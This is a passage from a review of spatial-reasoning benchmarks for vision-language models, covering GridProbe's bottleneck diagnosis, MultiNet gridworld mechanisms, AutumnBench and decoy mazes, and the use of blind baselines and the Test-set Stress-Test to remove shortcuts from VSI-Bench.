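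1. If the model can't reliably predict a single move even from text, its bottleneck is applying the rules. In Sokoban the third probe has five equally common outcomes, and in three of them something blocks the move. A model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 2/5, or 40%, so a model must score significantly above 40% to pass. The maze has three outcomes, one of them blocked, and the threshold is 2/3.
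2. If the model passes that check but has a significant visual cost on either of the first two probes and also on the puzzle played in turns, its bottleneck is perception.
3. Otherwise its bottleneck is planning.

The table gives percentages for five of the seven models. Where figures are paired, the first is for pictures and the second is for text. The puzzle scores are for play in turns. The first two columns of figures come from Sokoban boards.

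| Model | Row and column | One move, text | Sokoban | Maze | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 98.2 | 81.3 / 85.3 | 99.6 / 96.4 | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 83.3 | 81.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 | 46.7 / 84.4 | Perception |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 81.2 | 28.7 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 32.0 / 14.2 | Rules |
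| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 24.6 | 30.0 | 0.4 / 5.3 | 8.9 / 65.8 | Rules |

GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash read these boards well, and changing the format made little difference to how many puzzles they solved. Their Sokoban failures look like planning failures. Of the 140 levels they failed when playing in turns, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. When GPT-6.1 had to write the whole plan at once from a picture, its success rate fell from 78.7% with one box to 45.3% with three. Its success rate also fell with more boxes when the board was given as text.

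However, any model that passes the other two checks also gets the label "planning". Gemini 3.8 Flash gets it on the maze as well, where it solved every level turn by turn and 98% or more in a single reply. In that case, the label means only that the tests found no weakness earlier in the chain.

The weaker models' scores show why an easy puzzle can be more informative than a hard one. All five open-weight models solved less than 2% of Sokoban levels when they had to write the whole plan from a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved only 8.9% from text, so switching to pictures could lower its score by at most 8.9 points, and the measured drop was 7.6. In the maze, which it played in turns, it solved 84.4% from text, and the drop grew to 37.7 points. Its vision was no worse in the maze, but its higher text score left room for a larger drop.

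InternVL3.5-8B is harder to classify. It fails the check on single moves in both games, so its official bottleneck is the rules. Yet it solved 65.8% of mazes from text, compared with 7.1% for random moves, so it must be applying the rules somehow. It solved only 8.9% from pictures, and this gap of 56.9 points is larger than that of the model with the perception label. Its main problem in this game is probably perception too, but its official label doesn't reflect that because the rules check comes first.

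The name of that bottleneck is also a little misleading. Zhang and colleagues repeated the single-move questions without a board, telling the models what the next two squares contained. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct then scored 98.3% and InternVL3.5-8B scored 89.0%. These models know the rules but can't find the right two squares on the board, which is a spatial failure even when the board is text.

### Checking the diagnosis by training

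If a model fails at mazes because it misreads the board, teaching it to read boards should help, even if it never practises a maze. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They made 20,000 questions that asked the model to identify what was in a square of a pictured Sokoban board, locate a marked square, or copy the board as text. None involved a move or a plan. They trained only the parts of the network that process images and left its language model unchanged, so any improvement had to come from better reading.

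For comparison, they trained the same parts on 20,000 pictures of Sokoban levels, with complete solutions as the answers. The table shows results for mazes given as pictures, where the model gave its whole plan in a single reply.

| Training | Row and column | Sokoban | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Reading boards | 90.8% | 10.2% | 67.1% |
| Solutions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

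The training in reading raised maze success by 53 points, though it contained no mazes. This is strong evidence that poor reading had been limiting the model's performance. Adding row and column numbers to the edge of the picture, without any training, had already raised its maze score from 13.8% to 38.7%, so counting rows and columns was a large part of the problem.

A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, has the same architecture, but its diagnosed bottleneck was the rules. After reading lessons, its score on rows and columns rose from 11.2% to 100%, but its score on predicting single moves was still near chance, at 20.7%. This confirmed the prediction, based on the diagnosis, that better reading would not be enough.

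The failure of training on solutions is less conclusive, because the model also became much worse at locating squares. This suggests that the training damaged its vision, so we can't tell from this result whether solutions might teach planning. Zhang and colleagues also trained the language model on 8,000 levels with solutions. Its success rate at Sokoban from text, played in turns, fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, and it made more moves per turn and got stuck more often. Both training methods failed, but other ways of learning from solutions might work.

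The improvement in reading was also limited to one family of drawings, and the training made the model worse at reading some others. After training, the model could still locate squares when the researchers redrew the boards with new walls, boxes and players. On mazes from another generator, its score rose from 10.7% to 64.0% with familiar artwork, but only from 8.0% to 16.7% with new artwork. On mazes from another benchmark, VSP, which look different from all of these, its score fell from 49.3% to 17.5%. It also lost 17 points on a general test of image understanding.

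### Two notations for one maze

Visual cost isolates vision only if reading the text version adds no difficulty of its own. GridProbe's results show that this isn't always true. After the reading lessons, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 67.1% of mazes from pictures but only 52.0% from text, so its text score was not an upper limit on its ability to solve mazes.

The first probe gives a clearer example. Its text version marks the square in question with an X on a second, otherwise blank grid, so the model has to line up the two grids. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct correctly named the contents of 27.5% of squares in this format and 62.1% in pictures, so it scored 34.6 points lower on text. When Zhang and colleagues instead put brackets around the square in the main grid, the same model's text score rose to 85.8%, which was 23.7 points higher than its score on the unchanged pictures.

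Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared two text notations by giving models 50 mazes of each size in both. One was an adjacency list, which names each pair of connected cells, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other was a grid of characters in which a # stands for a wall. When prompted to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid.

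Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on methods tied to one notation and lack a robust model of space. The gap, at 43 mazes against 17, is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't hold across prompts or models. Without the prompt to reason, Gemini's results reversed, with 8% from the list and 34% from the grid. With the reasoning prompt, GPT-5-mini scored almost the same in both notations, 30% and 32%.

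The task may not be the same in the two notations. Every cell in these mazes is open, and the walls lie between cells, so a grid that draws walls as characters needs more than 25 characters for a 5×5 maze. The route through it may therefore be longer and its coordinates different. An adjacency list also states the connections between cells, which a reader of the grid has to find. People would presumably have the opposite preference, but their trouble with a long list of number pairs wouldn't show that they had no sense of space. A large gap between formats is a good reason to distrust a single score, but further tests are needed to show whether the weakness lies in reading one format or in planning.

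### Leaving the walking to a program

A simple program could take over some of the work from a model that can plan but makes mistakes in the details. Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) tested this in *Lost in Aggregation* with GPT-4o and two other older language models. They first compared four formats on mazes from 3×3 to 7×7. On average, the models solved 34% of the mazes from a list of open squares, 27% from a description in words, 15% from a map made of characters and 7% from a picture. They used the list for the rest of their tests.

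All three models failed on larger mazes. At 10×10, GPT-4o never wrote a complete correct route, although it picked the right branch at a junction 62% of the time when asked only that. Jiang and colleagues then had a program move through the maze and consult GPT-4o along the way. In one version, they prompted GPT-4o only to navigate the maze. In the other, they told it in the prompt that it was at a junction, and the program backed out of dead ends by itself. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached the goal.

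| GPT-4o's part | 7×7 | 10×10 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole route | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses directions, with a general prompt | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Chooses at junctions, and the program leaves dead ends | 94% | 80% | 70% |

The last two versions differ in both the prompt and the handling of dead ends, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. At 7×7, both called GPT-4o about equally often, 16 or 17 times per maze, so extra calls don't explain the difference at that size. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models work best when they make decisions at junctions within a framework that an algorithm provides.

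It isn't clear how much the decision-maker contributes. These mazes have no loops, so a wall follower would reach the goal every time without a language model. A 15×15 maze has 224 links, and each link takes two steps in these grids because the opening between two cells occupies its own square. A full circuit crosses each link twice, which takes 2 × 2 × 224 = 896 steps. The right-hand and left-hand routes to the goal together make up one circuit, so they average about 448 steps, compared with 650 for GPT-4o and its program.

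By the same calculation, a wall follower would average 198 steps at 10×10, where GPT-4o took 234, and 96 steps at 7×7, where GPT-4o took 79. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's averages may include runs in which it used up its permitted decisions without reaching the goal. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o's choices helped a little in the smallest of these mazes and that the program was mostly responsible for the results in the larger ones. Running the same program with random choices at the junctions, and the same limit on decisions, would directly measure how much GPT-4o's choices contributed.

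## MultiNet gridworld: adding and removing one mechanism at a time

An agent that fails in a maze with locked doors may have misread the picture, may not know what a key is for, or may have tried things in the wrong order. These faults need different remedies, but they all score zero on a pass-or-fail test. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld, a maze environment designed to tell them apart. A tester can add or remove one kind of mechanism without changing the drawing style, actions or scoring.

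### Four kinds of mechanism

The mazes are grids of 8×8 to 14×14 cells, seen from above. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up, toggle something, or declare that it is done. It is told which actions it can take and that it has to reach the goal, but not what the objects do.

| Mechanism | How it works | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door | The agent picks up the key while standing on it, then toggles the door from the next cell | Using something familiar |
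| Switch and gate | The agent toggles the switch while standing on it, and a gate elsewhere opens at once | Discovering what an unfamiliar object does |
| Chain | One mechanism blocks the way to another, such as a switch behind a locked door | Doing things in the right order |
| Distractor | A wrong key, a dead switch or a dead-end branch wastes the agent's time | Recovering from a mistake |

### An exact solver and a score for partial progress

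A program finds the shortest solution to every maze by breadth-first search, the algorithm that Rodríguez Salgado compared the models' written reasoning to. Each state in the search combines the agent's position, the direction it faces, what it carries, and which doors and gates are open, because standing in a cell with the key is different from standing there without it. A 14×14 maze with one key, one door and one gate has at most 196 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 6,272 states, which a computer can search quickly.

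The search gives d(s), the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from state s. If an attempt starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, its progress is

p = 1 − d(s_T)/d(s₀).

Suppose the shortest solution takes 40 actions. One agent fetches the key, opens the door and stops with 26 actions to go, so its progress is 1 − 26/40 = 0.35. Another agent ignores the key and walks to a cell separated from the goal only by the locked door. If it now needs 44 actions because it has to go back for the key, its progress is 1 − 44/40 = −0.10. The second agent would have scored higher if the score were based on distance alone.

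### Checking that each mechanism matters

Guruprasad and colleagues also ran a necessity check, which flags any mechanism whose removal leaves the maze solvable. For example, a switch might open a gate across one of two corridors to the goal. If the tester removes the switch, the gate stays shut, but the agent can still take the other corridor. An agent that solved this maze might have ignored the gate, so its success would not show whether it can use switches.

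In a maze that passes the check, an agent must operate every required mechanism to reach the goal, but it could do so by luck. A program that tried "toggle" on every cell it entered would flip every switch it stepped on without working out which gate any of them controls. Such a program would be a useful heuristic agent, but the study doesn't include one.

Two further checks require that each mechanism in a chain be out of reach until the agent has operated the one before it, and that no single distractor make the maze impossible.

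### Choosing what the models see

Before the main test, the researchers tried 12 ways of presenting the task on 15 separate mazes. Three models attempted each maze once under each condition, for a total of 540 attempts, or 45 per condition. In the baseline, the model saw a picture of the maze with a text description, the three previous pictures and one worked example, and it chose one action at a time. Each of the other conditions changed one thing. The table gives most of the results.

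| Change from the baseline | Mazes solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Extended thinking switched on | 30 |
| None | 27 |
| Prompt explains how each mechanism works | 25 |
| Model plans several steps at a time | 20 |
| Chat history builds up over three turns | 15 |
| No earlier pictures | 14 |
| Compass directions replace left and right turns | 12 |
| Model writes the whole solution at once | 11 |
| No text description of the current state | 5 |

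Removing the text description had by far the largest effect, much as switching from text to pictures did for the weaker models in GridProbe. Guruprasad and colleagues still chose pictures alone for the main test because they wanted the models to work out what each action had done by comparing one picture with the next. As a result, a test meant to isolate the discovery of mechanisms also depends heavily on how well the models read pictures.

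### Six solves in 150 attempts

Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted 50 mazes once. Claude solved four, and the other two solved one each. None of the solved mazes had a switch or a distractor, and none needed more than 45 actions.

A cut-off rule, rather than the move limit, ended 139 of the 150 attempts. It applied after 30 consecutive steps in which the agent had not moved, gained an object or operated anything. In its failed attempts, Claude spent 91% of its last 30 actions trying to move forward into a wall. The cut-off rule partly explains this figure, since it selects for endings in which nothing happens, but Claude could have spent those steps turning or trying objects. Its persistence suggests that it had misjudged where it was or which way it was facing. Kimi tended to return to places it had already visited, and Qwen spent a growing share of its actions turning.

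Models made less progress in longer mazes, averaging 0.287 in mazes that needed 30 actions or fewer and 0.070 in those that needed more than 60. Path length, together with which model was playing, accounted for 17.1% of the variation in progress, compared with 12.2% for the number of gates. But among mazes of up to 45 actions, the figures were 1.2% for path length and 25.5% for gates. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is length in long mazes and mechanisms in short ones.

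That is plausible, but these figures compare different mazes, and the longer ones may also contain more mechanisms. The environment could supply matched pairs of the same maze with and without its gate, but the study reports no such comparison. If the trip to the switch accounts for 12 of a maze's 40 actions, removing the switch and gate would leave 28, so the tester would have to lengthen a corridor to keep the two versions equally long.

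### Did the agents fail to discover the switch?

The main finding is that agents opened 15 doors but flipped only 2 switches. They failed all 105 attempts at mazes with a switch. In 38 of those attempts, an agent stood on a working switch, and one toggle would have opened the gate. Guruprasad and colleagues infer that the agents never discovered what a switch does. They think the opened doors show that the agents could see, navigate and act well enough.

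The paper gives the same totals (132 toggles, 15 doors and 2 switches) for the 105 attempts in mazes with a switch and for all 150 attempts. The totals can't be right for both, because four of the six solves were in mazes with doors and no switches. One of those four required two doors, so at least five door openings happened outside the 105 attempts. If the totals cover all 150, agents opened at most 10 doors in the mazes with switches, which makes the contrast smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

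Zero solves in 105 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In 67 of them, no agent stood on a working switch, so something else had already gone wrong. Many of these mazes were also long. Only 23 of the 50 mazes needed 45 actions or fewer, and at least 8 of those had a switch. If the five mazes the models solved had been drawn at random from the 23, there would have been about a 9% chance that none of them was among those 8.

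The 38 attempts in which an agent reached a switch are better evidence. At most two of them included a flip, so the agents almost never tried the obvious action in the right place. They toggled things less than once per attempt on average, and 115 of their 132 toggles did nothing. With only two flips, they had almost no chance to notice that a switch opens a gate. The agents therefore failed to experiment, or to notice that there was something to experiment on, and we can't tell whether they would have drawn the right conclusion from a flip.

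The agents may not have noticed the switch. It appears as a circle on a tile, which could look like decoration, and an agent may have walked across it on the way to somewhere else. Doors and switches also differ in ways other than familiarity. A key has the same colour as its door, but nothing in the picture links a switch to its gate. A locked door blocks the agent's path and opens in front of it, while a switch doesn't block the path and its effect happens elsewhere.

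Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion rests on a single unfamiliar mechanism and that its appearance might explain the result. Recolouring the objects could easily test this. If agents flip more switches when each switch has the same colour as its gate, or open fewer doors when keys and doors have different colours, the colour cue explains part of the contrast. The study also has no human baseline, so we don't know how many people would think of toggling the circle.

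### Telling the agent the rule

If agents fail because they don't know how the switch works, explaining it should help. In the preliminary test, the models solved 25 mazes with a prompt that explained every mechanism and 27 without it. This seems to count against the researchers' inference, although the models also had text descriptions, which may have made the mechanisms easier to recognise, and the paper doesn't say how many of the 15 mazes had switches. A decisive comparison would test the same explanation with pictures alone.

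*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind. Models explore two text-based worlds whose rules contradict the manual, then solve new problems without further experiments. One world is a small programming language in which an instruction counts positions from one, not from zero as in the manual. In a separate "open-book" condition, the models receive the complete rules before exploring.

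In the other world, a system of formal logic, the ten models scored between 96% and 100% when given the rules. After exploring by themselves, they scored between 60% and 81%, even counting only the best of each model's three runs, so discovering the rules was clearly the obstacle. In the programming world, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.5% when told the rules and 88.1% in its best run after exploring, so practice evidently helped it use them. It had started at 11.0%, and extra turns without feedback left all ten models at 11.0% or less. Some recent models can therefore learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, at least in text, although success is erratic. Three runs by Kimi K3 in the programming world ended between 5.7% and 79.0%.

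A lack of memory may also explain the failures in MultiNet, where each request to the model stood alone and didn't include its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, tripled when the software running the test kept the model's reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the same benchmark when it could carry forward notes of its choosing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with a different set-up.

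However, poor memory can't easily explain why an agent never tries the switch. The gate opens immediately and in full view, so an agent that flipped the switch would need only the pictures before and after to see the effect. Better memory might still help the agent keep track of which objects it had already tried.

### AutumnBench: exploring first, answering later

In a maze, an agent has to discover the mechanisms and reach the goal in the same attempt. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol, WorldTest, that separates discovering the mechanisms from reaching a goal. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. It then attempts a task that depends on what it learned. Because exploration gives no reward, the agent can't pass by repeating a sequence of moves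 that was rewarded before.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each. In the first, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing part of the last picture from six options. In the second, a rule changes during the test, and the agent must identify when. In the third, the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without using resets.

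Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and report a human score of 90.2%. The best of the first five models, o3, scored 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested later, scored 39.9%. The gap comes partly from how they calculated the human score. For each task they took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, to represent an attentive participant. On a pass-or-fail task, five successes in 20 attempts are therefore enough for full marks, while each model had only one attempt.

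On the arrangement task, an agent acting at random for up to 1,000 steps succeeded 39.9% of the time on average, more than any of the first five models, which scored between 14.0% and 34.9%. Guessing the missing picture succeeds 16.7% of the time (one in six). On the task with a changing rule, even a very late answer earns about 0.2 points. Random actions triggered the change in 80% of cases, so a program that acted at random and then picked the last picture would average at least 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.

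The average of these three figures is about 24%. Three of the first five models scored below that overall, and the other two scored 25.6% and 27.5%. The comparison may favor the random program, since the models may have taken far fewer than 1,000 steps. Still, these scores are little evidence that the five models had learned how the worlds work. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than the random program would.

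AutumnBench also measures the share of a world's rules that an agent triggers while exploring, which would have been useful to know in MultiNet. People triggered 92.5% of the rules, and the first five models triggered between 69.3% and 82.5%. These models had therefore produced most of the relevant evidence, unlike the MultiNet agents with their two flipped switches, but they used it poorly. People were also more likely to repeat similar moves after a reset, as an experimenter would to isolate the effect of one change. Warrier and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that this habit causes people's better scores.

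A low score doesn't prove that an agent has learned nothing, however. A program with direct access to the true rules also scored below people on all three tasks. On the arrangement task, it searched only ten moves ahead.

### Decoy mazes: a goal that looks close

The distractors in MultiNet waste an agent's time. A decoy maze instead places the goal right beside the start, with an obstacle between them, so the direct move is forbidden. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) used such mazes to test Wan2.2-14B, a model that turns a picture and a written prompt into a short video. The prompt asked for an elf that walks to a gift without entering a frozen lake.

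| Maze | Moves in shortest route | Videos that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Very short route | 1–2 | 60% |
| Mostly lake, with one narrow corridor | 3–7 | 69% |
| Decoy, with the gift one cell away behind a lake cell | 4–5 | 6% |
| Detour, with the gift two cells away behind a wall of lake | 8 | 29% |
| Detour on a larger grid | 12 | 0% |

In 55% of the failures on the decoy mazes, the elf entered the lake. In the corridor mazes, the model usually avoided far more lake on routes of similar length, which suggests that neither the lake nor the length of the route was the problem. Newman and colleagues conclude that the sight of a nearby goal overrides the constraint. If so, the shortcut resembles that of the Animal-AI agents that kept pushing at a transparent barrier with food behind it.

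The detour mazes complicate this explanation. They also have a nearby gift behind a lake, and their shortest route is longer, yet the model did better on the 8-move version than on the decoys. When it failed on the detours, the gift usually slid towards the elf. Newman and colleagues attribute these failures to the length of the route, but with only four decoy mazes and two 8-move detours, the particular mazes may explain the difference. A matched pair of mazes would be more informative. Both would have the same lake and start, but in one the gift would be moved to a cell that is no longer next to the elf but still takes five moves to reach.

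## VSI-Bench: answering spatial questions without seeing

In MultiNet, models did much worse when testers removed the text description and left only the pictures. In many vision tests, by contrast, a model can answer a good share of the questions from the text without looking. VSI-Bench, a popular test of spatial reasoning, has this weakness, which is hard to fix. According to *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the test has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. The questions ask, for example, how many chairs a room contains, how far apart two objects are, or in what order objects appear. Some are multiple choice, while others ask for a number and give partial credit for near misses.

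### What a blind baseline misses

*Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind baseline for questions about street scenes recorded by several cameras on a vehicle. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% with the pictures and 53.8% without them, while guessing would have scored 37.5%. The text alone therefore accounted for about 16 of the 21 points by which the models beat chance. Gholami and colleagues had deliberately left out questions that general knowledge could answer, such as the size of a familiar object, so the high score without pictures was not obvious in advance.

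An even simpler check is to give the most common answer to every question of a given type. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports how this method, people and models score on VSI-Bench. Overall, the method scores 34.0, GPT-5 scores 55.0 and people score 79.2. But more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and near misses earn partial credit, so always answering "2" scores 62.1 on counting without using the video. That is higher than the counting scores of GPT-5 (53.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (46.0).

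A blind baseline is unlikely to reveal this cue. A model that has not seen VSI-Bench has not learned how often the answer is "2", so it will do badly without the video, and the test will look sound. A model trained on similar questions may well have learned this. Spatial-MLLM-4B, a small model built for spatial tasks, beat GPT-5 by 13 points on counting but trailed it by 9 points overall. This is consistent with the model having learned the common answers in training, although it may also have become better at counting.

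### Prior knowledge and answer statistics

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shortcuts that use prior knowledge from shortcuts that use patterns in a test's answers. A model can estimate a refrigerator's height from what it has read about refrigerators, but it can't learn from general reading that the answer to a VSI-Bench counting question is usually "2".

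Prior knowledge seems to matter most on MMMU, a set of picture-based questions from many academic subjects. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. Brown and colleagues also compared three sizes of another model, LLaVA-OneVision. Its score without visual input rose with model size on MMMU, as expected if larger models know more facts, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

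The statistical patterns can be strong. In CV-Bench, a test that uses single pictures, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases in none of the 42 that mention them.

To see what a model could learn from such patterns, Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions, generated with VSI-Bench's own templates but from different rooms. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). Nearly all of the improvement was thus possible without video, even though the model had never trained on the test itself.

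This makes high scores by specially trained models hard to interpret. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 on VSI-Bench for a model with only 4 billion parameters, not far below the human score of 79.2. The model's training data included several large collections of spatial questions. If those collections share VSI-Bench's patterns, the model may have gained some of its score by learning those patterns. Testing the trained model without the video would help show how much.

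### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues propose that designers look for learnable patterns before they release a test. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, trains a model on part of the test and examines it on the rest:

1. Split the questions at random into five groups, called folds. For VSI-Bench, each fold has 1,026 questions.
2. Take a language model that receives only text, here Qwen2-7B, and train it on the questions and correct answers in four of the folds.
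3. Give it the fifth fold and record a bias score, s(x), for each question x. On a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. On a numerical question, it is the partial-credit score of the model's answer.
4. Repeat from the original model with a different fold held back each time, until every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.

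The average of s(x) over all the questions shows how well a blind model can do once it knows the test's habits. Some of that success may come from prior knowledge, so Brown and colleagues subtract the score of the same model before training:

gain = average s(x) after training − average s(x) before training.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
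| VSI-Bench, numerical only | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding the scores.)

MMStar is a useful comparison because its designers chose questions that require vision. Before training, the blind model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two tests would have seemed equally sound under an ordinary blind baseline. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. GPT-4o could answer half of MMMU blind, but training on MMMU's questions barely improved Qwen2-7B's score, which suggests that GPT-4o's blind answers came from prior knowledge.

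The exact gains depend on the scoring method and can vary between runs. If Brown and colleagues count correct answers on MMMU instead of averaging probabilities, the gain is 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. On CV-Bench, the gain ranges from about 13 to 18 points across runs.

Random folds could also exaggerate the gain, because questions about one room can fall into different folds. A model might learn something about a particular kitchen from four questions and use it to answer a fifth. When Brown and colleagues put all the questions about a room in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so this overlap accounted for little of the gain.

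To identify individual cues, they also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on hand-chosen features of each question. On questions about the size of an object, the forest scored 61.4 without any visual input. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench, for example, average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so the average is nearly always a good answer. People scored 60.4 on these questions, according to *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*. Unlike them, the forest had learned from the correct answers to other questions, but because that was enough to match their score, a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model measures what it sees.

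The Stress-Test assesses the questions rather than any particular model. A gain of 17.9 points shows that the questions contain patterns a model can learn, but only a blind run of a given model can show whether it has learned them. A small gain would not rule out such patterns, since a stronger text-only model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed.

### Removing the predictable questions

Designers can use the bias scores to decide which questions to rewrite or remove. Iterative Bias Pruning automates the removal. A program removes a batch of the questions with the highest scores, calculates new scores for the rest, and repeats until it reaches a set number of removals or no remaining score is above a chosen limit. It recalculates the scores because removing questions can create new shortcuts. For example, if the program removes enough questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best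 guess.

Brown and colleagues judge the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without video. The gap could also change just because the test is smaller, so they compare each pruned version with versions that have the same number of questions removed at random.

To make the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, they wrote separate filters for each type of question instead of using this automatic procedure. One filter, for instance, removes objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The table shows the results for the LLaVA-Video-7B model they trained on 10,000 questions.

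| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased with hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal | – | – | 12.2 to 12.4 |

All three reduced versions lose 54% of the questions. The filters lowered the blind score by 12.7 points and the sighted score by 8.4, widening the gap between them by 4.3 points. Random removal did not change the gap, so the widening depended on which questions the filters removed. Automatic pruning widened the gap by 1.7 to 2.3 points. A milder automatic version, which removed 19.5% of the questions and did not treat each type separately, had a gap of 12.4 points.

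On MMMU, where there was little to learn, automatic pruning changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removal produced. This was expected, but Brown and colleagues call it a weak control because this model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either. The gap there widened clearly only for the two models with the highest blind scores on the original test.

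The debiased version keeps only 2,362 of the 5,130 questions, and the filters removed a much larger share of some question types than of others. Among questions about the direction of an object, they removed 85.7% of the medium ones and 2.3% of the easy ones, which raised the share of easy questions in that group from 22% to 55%. A model's scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and Brown and colleagues release the debiased version as a separate test.

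The debiased version also still contains shortcuts. Training on the 10,000 questions raised the blind score on it by 11.7 points and the score with video by 17.4 points. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the Stress-Test on the remaining questions. Balancing a dataset has limits even in theory, and there is no single correct set of questions to remove. When the language model and the random forest each chose 200, only about 19 appeared on both lists.

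Later papers have sometimes concluded too much from scores on this version. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) describes it as designed to eliminate language shortcuts and takes its models' high scores on it as confirmation that they understand space. The scores do make it less likely that the models relied on the removed patterns. But a model trained on spatial questions can still earn many points blind, without the video, so its blind score on the same version would be better evidence.

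Instead of removing questions, designers could film dishwashers of unusual sizes or ask more about objects whose sizes vary widely, such as ceiling lights, which in VSI-Bench average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. This would keep the test large but take more work.

### Navigation with one input removed

Researchers who build navigation agents met the same problem earlier. In one task, an agent follows a route written in English, such as "walk past the bar and turn right", through pictures of a real house. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) trained agents on this task with the pictures, the instructions, or both replaced by zeros. With this training, the agents could learn the task's patterns, which an untrained blind model can't do.

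The table shows how often the agents reached the destination in houses they had not seen before. Thomason and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. In one, the agent always moved along the correct route, whatever it chose. In the other, it followed its own choices and learned how to get back on course.

| Input | Trained on the correct route | Trained on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and instructions | 19.6% | 21.8% |
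| Instructions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Pictures only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

With the first method, the agent without pictures did better than the agent with both inputs. Even the agent with neither input beat the 16.3% success rate of a program that walked up to five steps in a random direction. All the agents still received their previous move and information about which moves were possible, such as whether a wall was in the way. They could also learn patterns in the routes, such as that a left turn rarely comes immediately after a right turn.

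The second method reversed the result, so part of the problem was that the first had not taught the full agent to use its pictures well. Still, the best full agent (21.8%) did no better than the best agent without pictures (22.1%). Comparing the full agent only with the random program (16.3%) would have made it look as if the agent was using its pictures.

Thomason and colleagues also tested agents that answer questions about simulated rooms. On one set of questions, a model given only the questions got 48.8% right, compared with 64.0% for the full model, because many questions had a common answer. Half of the bathtubs, for example, were grey. On another set, whose designers arranged the objects at random, the question-only model scored 41.7%, no better than chance, and the full model scored 88.3%. Randomising the scenes evidently removed the cue without making the task impossible.

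### Lost on Campus

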